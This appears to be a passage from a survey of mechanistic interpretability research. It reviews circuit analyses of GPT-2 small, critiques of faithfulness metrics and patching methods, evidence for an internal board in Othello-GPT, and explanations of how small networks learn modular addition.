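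To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared how far the model's predictions moved, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions called KL divergence:

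$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change when only copy suppression is kept}}{\text{change when the head's direct effect is removed}}.$$

The result was 76.9%. This account of a language model component is unusually full because it covers all kinds of text rather than one kind of sentence. It doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act, and it covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though that is most of what the head does.

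Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the repair to the two negative heads. The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the names, and they attend more when that output disappears, though how this happens is only partly clear.

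It is also unclear why negative heads form. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't fully explain these heads. It could still explain the backup heads.

### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching on a numerical task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They calculated the total probability of the valid two-digit endings minus that of the invalid ones, and this difference averaged 81.7 percentage points for the model.

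For the comparison prompts, they changed the start year to end in "01", which rules out almost no end years. In the circuit they found, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. When the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the score was 72.7 points, or about 89% of the original. When they swapped these inputs, the score fell to −36.6.

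Two of the attention heads in the greater-than circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the clearest induction heads in the indirect object identification circuit, so a head's role in one circuit does not fully describe it. A study of heads alone would miss the greater-than circuit's main computation, which happens in the MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues found that other tasks requiring a greater-than comparison activate the same circuit. They described the mechanism as something between memorisation and real mathematical competence.

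### Prompts that should defeat the name circuit

The indirect object identification circuit has become the most studied circuit in any language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe it when asked. Many researchers have used the circuit to test methods, and others have returned to GPT-2 small to test the circuit itself.

If the model works by removing repeated names, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. This supports their account, because they used their knowledge of the circuit to predict the weakness. But the model was still right far more often than it would be if it only removed repeated names.

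Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the published circuit on such prompts as well as the full model. They expected the circuit to fail, yet it did better than the model it was supposed to explain:

| Prompt | Model's logit gap | Circuit's logit gap | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
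| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

They traced this to the way researchers test a circuit, which is to replace every path outside it with an average. In the published circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path into the duplicate-token heads, because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. The circuit therefore never receives the information that "Mary" is repeated too, so the test in effect gives it the answer. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

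The researchers then looked for the circuit that the model actually uses on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections when "Mary" appears twice or 20 more when it appears three times. These larger circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit gap, respectively. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

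The heads keep much the same roles, but the original explanation doesn't fully account for the model's behavior. Removing the repeated names leaves no answer when both are repeated, yet the model still preferred the right one about 89% of the time when "Mary" appeared twice. Something else must help it choose, possibly the previous-token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first. The model does perform better on these prompts when the right name comes first.

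### Faithfulness scores that depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept to the original task and changed the details of the test. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but had tested it by ablating whole heads outside it. They replaced activations with averages and kept each head only at the token positions where it was supposed to work. Each of these choices has a reasonable alternative:

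- **Ablating connections instead of heads** gave substantially higher scores.
- **Replacing activations with those from another prompt**, instead of an average, tended to give lower scores.
- **Ignoring token positions** gave lower scores.

Depending on the combination, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matches the original claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit outperforms the full model, so it does not describe the model faithfully, because it must leave out something that lowers the model's performance.

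The percentage also depends on how it is averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit gaps over all prompts and then calculated one percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure, because the full model's gap is tiny on some prompts. For example, a prompt scores 1,000% if the full model's gap is 0.1 and the circuit's is 1. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. These extremes come more from the formula than from the circuit, but even the middle half of the scores covered a wide range. The circuit matches the model well on average partly because its overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

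Miller and colleagues argue that choosing an ablation method partly means choosing which question to ask. They examined tiny transformers compiled from known code, so the correct circuit should have been beyond dispute. In one of them, a connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential, while replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing and makes it appear irrelevant. Similarly, an ablation of GPT-2 small that averages over other sentences about people preserves the information that a name should come next. It tests only how the model chooses between names, and the 87% figure applies only to that choice.

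### Patching a single direction

Heads are coarse units, and researchers would like to know which direction in a component's activation carries a given piece of information. They can patch just one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are a component's activations on two prompts, the patched activation is

$$a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output using three hidden neurons, with activations $(x, 0, x)$. The output is the third neuron's activation plus twice the second's. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

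Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch gives exactly the intended output, but it does so by activating the second neuron, which the network never normally uses. The information comes from the first neuron and affects the output through the second.

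Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained directions to carry the position signal, so that patching would make the model choose the wrong name. They looked in the MLP of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream after that layer. They also removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later components, which they estimated for the residual stream from what the name movers read:

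| What they patched | Fall in logit gap | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction appears to control nearly half of the model's preference, but removing a part of it that can't influence the output by itself eliminates most of that effect. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion and expect such illusions to be common in MLP layers.

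Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov's group used to find the directions. They applied the proposed test to the third neuron in the three-neuron example, which both groups agree is the right answer. Removing its inactive part leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject a correct explanation too. They also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. A large fall in the logit gap may change no answers, for instance if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that three components with an effect of that size would be enough to change the answer.

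The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2 small. When Wu and colleagues reran the experiment, their direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. Their objection to the test is sound, but the table includes a simpler reason for caution that doesn't depend on it. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP normally carries the position signal.

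In the rerun, heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most in layer 8, as Wang and colleagues had reported, but a direction across those two heads flipped fewer than 20% of answers. Wu and colleagues needed all the heads in the layer to recover the full effect. The published circuit appears to include only the main contributors to a signal that is spread across more heads.

### Features of GPT-2 that later models lack

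Unlike many later models, GPT-2 was trained with dropout and uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The shared matrix biases a model toward predicting the current token again, and McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads might form partly to counteract this. Pythia has neither feature and shows weaker copy suppression, though it also differs from GPT-2 in other ways.

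Layer normalisation also complicates the analysis of nearly all transformers, including GPT-2. It rescales the residual stream before each layer and before the logits, so researchers can only approximate how much one head contributes to the answer. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* shows that further training can remove layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model with a small loss of accuracy, which makes these calculations exact. However, the resulting networks differ slightly from the ones that earlier papers described.

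The most important difference for the name circuit is how the model represents position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's vector at the input. Heads can then copy position information from the residual stream. Wang and colleagues believe the duplicate-token heads do this, but they did not confirm it from the weights. Llama, Qwen and Pythia models add no position vector to the residual stream. They use rotary embeddings, which adjust queries and keys inside each attention head according to their positions. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) includes Llama and Qwen models that also do the name task. If these models point to the repeated name by its position, they must get that position in some other way.

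## Othello-GPT and the evidence for an internal board

The work on GPT-2 small explained how a network performs particular tasks. Othello-GPT became a reference model for the broader question of whether a network that only learns to predict sequences also forms an internal model of the process behind them. Some critics of language models argue that these models memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network forms an internal model of the board game Othello. The exact position in Othello can be calculated from a list of moves, which gave the study a ground truth that studies of ordinary text lack.

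People have drawn three conclusions from Othello-GPT: that researchers can read the board from its activations, that the network uses this board to choose moves, and that language models trained on text also have "world models". Each conclusion needs its own evidence. There is very good evidence that the board is readable, but the conclusion about models trained on text is based mostly on analogy.

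### A game in which discs change colour

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. For example, if B2 holds a black disc and C2 and D2 hold white ones, black can play E2 to turn both white discs black. The game record lists this move only as "E2", so a reader has to work out the flips, and one disc may flip many times.

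Othello-GPT's only input is the sequence of moves in a game. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, and the network is given no explicit information that B4 is next to C4 or that a board exists. It is a transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at 25 million parameters. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games between people, from a collection of about 140,000. Most later work uses the random-move version, which learned to play legally rather than to win.

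That version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games that weren't in its training data was still 0.02%, so memorised sequences can't explain its performance.

### Reading the board and editing it

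The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, each a small network with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7% at Othello-GPT's best layer. They were wrong on about 25% on an untrained network, so the probes' own computation does not by itself explain their accuracy on Othello-GPT.

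To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They chose a square, decided what it should hold instead, and changed the activations until the probe gave the edited board $B'$. If $x$ is an activation vector and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output $p(x)$ is from $B'$, each step is

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

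where $\alpha$ sets the step size. They made this edit at the latest move, from layer 4 through to the last layer, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the network's top $N$ predictions should match them. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that appeared. Across 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits worked at least as well on positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on the board that the probe reads, because the network could not have learned the right moves for those positions in training.

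The same edits show which squares matter for a given move. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way". That made Othello-GPT look like a counterexample to the idea that features are directions, which *Zoom In* had proposed and *Toy Models of Superposition* had assumed.

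Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had performed poorly because of how the squares were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both, so legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When they labelled squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with at most about 75% for black and white labels.

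A little algebra explains the gap. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, is then

$$c = t\,m.$$

If the network stores $m$ as a direction, a linear probe can read it. Recovering the colour requires multiplying $m$ by $t$, which a linear probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A nonlinear probe can approximate this multiplication, which is why it worked on the original labels.

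The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, without repeated optimisation. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc. Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reported near-perfect edits.

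Makelov and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small is a reason for some caution here, since a patch can produce the right output through a path the network doesn't normally use. The weights provide a separate check for empty squares. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the first-layer attention heads write when a square has been played, and found that it points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.86). They also found heads that attend only to one player's moves, which fits a board divided into mine and yours.

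The result strengthened many researchers' confidence in linear features. This was partly justified, because the hypothesis suggested that a linear code should exist, and looking for one led to better edits. But the test is easier to pass if researchers can relabel the data until a linear probe succeeds. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem. If a network stored the square of a distance, that could be called a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for its square, depending on one's perspective. The mine/yours labels are more convincing than an arbitrary relabelling because they follow from the rules of the game and because adding the directions changes the predicted moves.

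### What the positions of the discs give away

How impressive is 75% or 99%? A probe can score well on Othello without reading any flips, because many squares are empty and many discs keep their original colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board can be predicted without the network. The baseline uses the move number, whether and when each square was played, and which player placed the disc there, so it describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg then expressed each probe's accuracy as a share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score:

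$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

Garg tested the Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had released, using 1,000 new games:

| Labels | Probe | Probe accuracy | Baseline without flips | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 74.5% | 80% | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

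The linear black/white probe scores below the baseline, so disc placement alone can explain its accuracy, and the result is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/theirs result is good evidence that it does, because the probe gets nearly every square right, while predictions based only on placement get about a fifth of squares wrong.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates the original finding. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier studies. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe reached 98.3%, which would close roughly nine tenths of the gap between the same baseline and perfect accuracy. Garg also notes that a baseline with some rough rules for predicting flips would score higher than 80%. A high probe score therefore shows that the activations reflect the flips, but it is only weak evidence about how the network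 computes them.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't work out the board as a person would, by applying each move's flips in turn, because a full game has about 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues did find a direction for discs that have just flipped, and subtracting it changes the predicted moves.

Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh and colleagues recount that one neuron in an early layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is often right, since a disc on A4 may well have captured along that row, but it doesn't check who owned the discs on B4 and C4. The network would need many other rules to correct this rule's mistakes. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that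 a more compact algorithm also exists.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules that describe individual neurons. For each MLP neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed high when neurons like these were replaced with their trees, but dropped sharply when they were removed.

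They also tested whether individual neurons do what the trees describe. For each playable square, they picked two patterns of discs that would make a move there legal. They then switched off the neurons matched to one pattern and counted how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. The probability fell this far in 5.8% of positions where the matched pattern made the move legal, and in 1.5% of positions where the other pattern made it legal. Outside the centre of the board, the figures were 7.7% and 0.8%. The neurons have specific roles, but in most positions the network still gave the move a fair probability without them, so other mechanisms must contribute.

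Some of these results support the bag-of-heuristics idea less than others. The best-explained neurons are in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns the board into legal moves. A neuron that detects "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs and the one after that is mine" applies the actual rule of Othello at one location, and it uses the board to do so, as the editing experiments would suggest. Shortcuts such as the A4 rule belong to the earlier layers, which build the board, and the trees explain those layers less well. Singh and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Maar that found circuits that don't work by local rules and that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

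The network doesn't always need the full board to predict legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found positions where the network correctly predicted every legal move at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read every square. This became more common towards the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Edits to the internal board still worked in this phase, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for the unedited network. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, only some of which use the board.

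### Does the board help with new tasks?

If a network has learned how a game works, that knowledge should help it learn something new about the game. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples instead of what its activations contain. For Othello, it works as follows:

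1. Train a network to predict the next move.
2. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1. Different sequences of moves that lead to the same position get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, then record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random labels, 100 times in all.

No single answer is correct for an unseen position, so the researchers did not score accuracy. They checked whether the predictions treated the board as the thing that matters. If $\phi(x)$ is the board after sequence $x$, and $\hat m(x)$ is the fine-tuned network's prediction, the two measures are

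$$R = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad D = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ is high when sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and $D$ is high when different boards often get different predictions. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In randomly chosen games, two sequences that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well by checking whether the sequences contain the same moves. To prevent this shortcut, they chose one position and used only the 210 ten-move openings that reach it.

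They trained their own networks, a 12-layer transformer and four of other designs, and did not test Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. The paper gives the share of legal top predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another. The table compares networks fine-tuned from random weights with networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves:

| Network | $R$, random weights | $R$, after Othello | $D$, random weights | $D$, after Othello |
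|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

A network that guessed at random would score 0 on $R$ and 1 on $D$, so the fall in $D$ is partly a result of more consistent answers. Learning Othello made predictions for the same board considerably more consistent in the recurrent network and the two Mamba models. The transformer's result is the troubling one, because its $R$ did not improve and its $D$ fell substantially.

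Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned Mamba models to predict the board itself, the predicted boards often had some squares wrong but still implied the right set of legal moves. This makes sense, because training rewarded the networks only for getting the legal moves right.

The original Othello-GPT must keep more than the legal moves, because many boards share the same legal moves and a probe of its activations gets 99% of squares right. The findings are compatible if a network can hold an accurate board without relying on it when it learns a new task. Its activations also contain other information, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on 100 random labels does little to stop the network from using it. The fine-tuning result is still evidence against a "world model" in the stronger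 sense of a general understanding of the game that the network can apply elsewhere. Networks with better scores on the two measures also did better on more natural tasks, such as predicting which colour has more discs, so the weakness isn't confined to random labels.

### Other networks and other games

Linear probes can recover the board from networks of different depths. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with between one and eight layers. Even the smallest, with a single attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes on the first layer were about equally accurate in networks of every depth, and in the eight-layer network they reached 91%, above Garg's baseline.

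Whether a network uses its internal board depends on how many layers it has. Editing the board changed the predictions of a four-layer model with one head per layer much as it did in the eight-layer model. It had no such effect in one-layer models, whose predictions don't seem to depend on the board even though it is largely correct. In the eight-layer model, the probes were most accurate near the end, but edits to a single layer worked best in the middle and did nothing in the last two layers, apparently because the network has already used the board by then.

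Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. To compare what the models had learned, the researchers rotated one model's final activations to line up with another's and measured their similarity. Without matched examples to guide the alignment, the similarity ranged from 73% to 97%, depending on the pair.

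This seems to be weaker evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, although Yuan and Søgaard consider it much stronger. They did not check the activations against the actual board, and two models might resemble each other because both record which moves have been played. They also compared versions trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal predictions about 24–38% of the time on random games. The study shows that many architectures can learn to play legally. The similarity of their activations suggests, but doesn't establish, that all seven contain the board Nanda's group found.

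Chess provides a less direct comparison. Li and colleagues took their idea from Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained models on records of chess games. Those models predicted legal moves well enough to suggest that they tracked the board, but the study did not look inside them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. It found that the network represents good future moves and that its choices depend on them in some positions. Leela receives the contents of every square as input, so studying it can't show whether a network would discover the board from a list of moves. The finding does suggest that a network with a board can learn to look ahead, which Othello-GPT would not have needed to do to predict random legal games.

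### From Othello to text

Othello-GPT is a prominent example in the debate over whether language models understand anything about the world. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use it as a case study and treat the edits as confirmation that the board plays a causal role. Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics, since one counterexample is enough.

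Othello-GPT is much weaker evidence of what a model trained on text has learned. Othello is unusually favourable to an internal board because the moves determine the position exactly, the rules never change, and the network trained on millions of games in which one wrong square could make a prediction illegal. Text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly, and a model can predict much of it without tracking the situation it describes. In Yuan and Søgaard's study, models first trained on text also had no clear advantage in learning the game. With 200,000 random games, for instance, Llama 2 made illegal predictions 33% of the time if it had first been trained on text and 17% if it had not.

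Garg applied the same kind of baseline to studies of text models, with mixed results. Earlier probes had predicted the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations. The spelling of a place name alone predicts its coordinates surprisingly well, but for places around the world and in the United States, the probes closed 63–77% of the gap that spelling left. For places within New York City, they did no better than spelling. Probes for a user's age, gender, education or social status also did little or no better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The geographical results suggest that Llama 2 holds some knowledge of where places are beyond what the spelling of their names reveals. But a fixed map is simpler than a board that changes with every move, and these comparisons don't test whether the model uses the map.

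The choice between a world model and a set of heuristics may also be too simple. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models contain both kinds of mechanism, and that the useful question is which one handles a given task. Othello-GPT fits that description. Its internal board is accurate, but the model seems to build it partly from unreliable local rules and sometimes doesn't need it. Li and colleagues were cautious about text and left it to future work. As an intermediate step, they suggested studying language models whose training data happen to include game records, where researchers could still check the internal board against the real one.

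## Modular addition: one task, several explanations

Researchers could check Othello-GPT's internal board against the real one, but they had no such check on how the network builds the internal board. Modular addition seemed easier to explain fully, because the task is simple enough that a person might work out every step of the network's computation. Adding two numbers modulo $p$ means taking the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. On a clock face, for example, four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

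In 2023, a group led by Neel Nanda reported that it had fully reverse-engineered small networks trained on modular addition. Other researchers have since revised the group's explanation several times, often using the same networks or close copies of them.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on partial tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97, then tested whether the networks could fill in the missing entries. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

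Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the hidden half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking. It surprised people because once a network has fitted its training data, further training usually does little to improve its performance on new data.

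The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, cutting the training set by one percentage point of the table lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and held-out examples tended to rise together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training.

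Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and in models other than neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned.

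### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. They concluded that it uses trigonometry:

1. It turns each number into an angle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/p$, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
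2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. It compares the result with the angle for every candidate answer $c$. The cosine of the difference is 1 when $c$ is right and lower otherwise.
4. It does this at a few frequencies and adds up the cosines:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Angles take care of the remainder automatically, since adding $p$ to a number only turns its angle through complete circles.

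Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each number is worth about 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257 degrees and 4 becomes 206. They add up to 463 degrees, which is 103 degrees past a full circle, the angle for 2. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
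| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the right answer ahead of its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60.

With 113 candidates, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

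Several measurements supported this account. The formula above, with a fitted weight for each of the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Networks trained from four other random seeds also relied on only a few frequencies, but the frequencies differed each time.

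Nanda and colleagues then used the frequencies to study grokking. They tracked how well the network performed with only its key frequencies, and how well it performed on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually developed a mechanism that relied on the key frequencies, although its test loss hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test loss dropped suddenly.

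### From addition to shuffling cards

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The ways of shuffling five cards form another group, called $S_5$, which has 120 members. Unlike in addition, order matters in $S_5$, so doing shuffle $a$ and then shuffle $b$ can give a different result from doing $b$ first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each member so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining members. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the network would multiply $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ to get $\rho(ab)$, and then score each candidate $c$ by

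$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ changes nothing, which happens when $c=ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace comes to $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. Nanda's formula is therefore a special case.

In the most closely examined $S_5$ network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. Removing the directions for the product of these matrices from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

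The researchers then trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds each. They found signs of the same algorithm in all of them, but across 50 seeds on $S_5$, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The researchers had expected the networks to tend toward simpler representations, but the networks often learned more complex ones than they needed.

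Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong from weak universality and concluded that their results supported only the weak form. On this view, studying one network can reveal the principle that networks share, but not which representations another network will use.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon questioned even the shared principle. They trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that it did not depend on the input. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the two networks combined the numbers differently.

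They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock. Adding angles requires multiplying cosines and sines, which ordinary attention can do because it multiplies attention weights by values. Fixed attention can't, so the second network needed another method. Zhong and colleagues called that method the Pizza. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For points at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the average is

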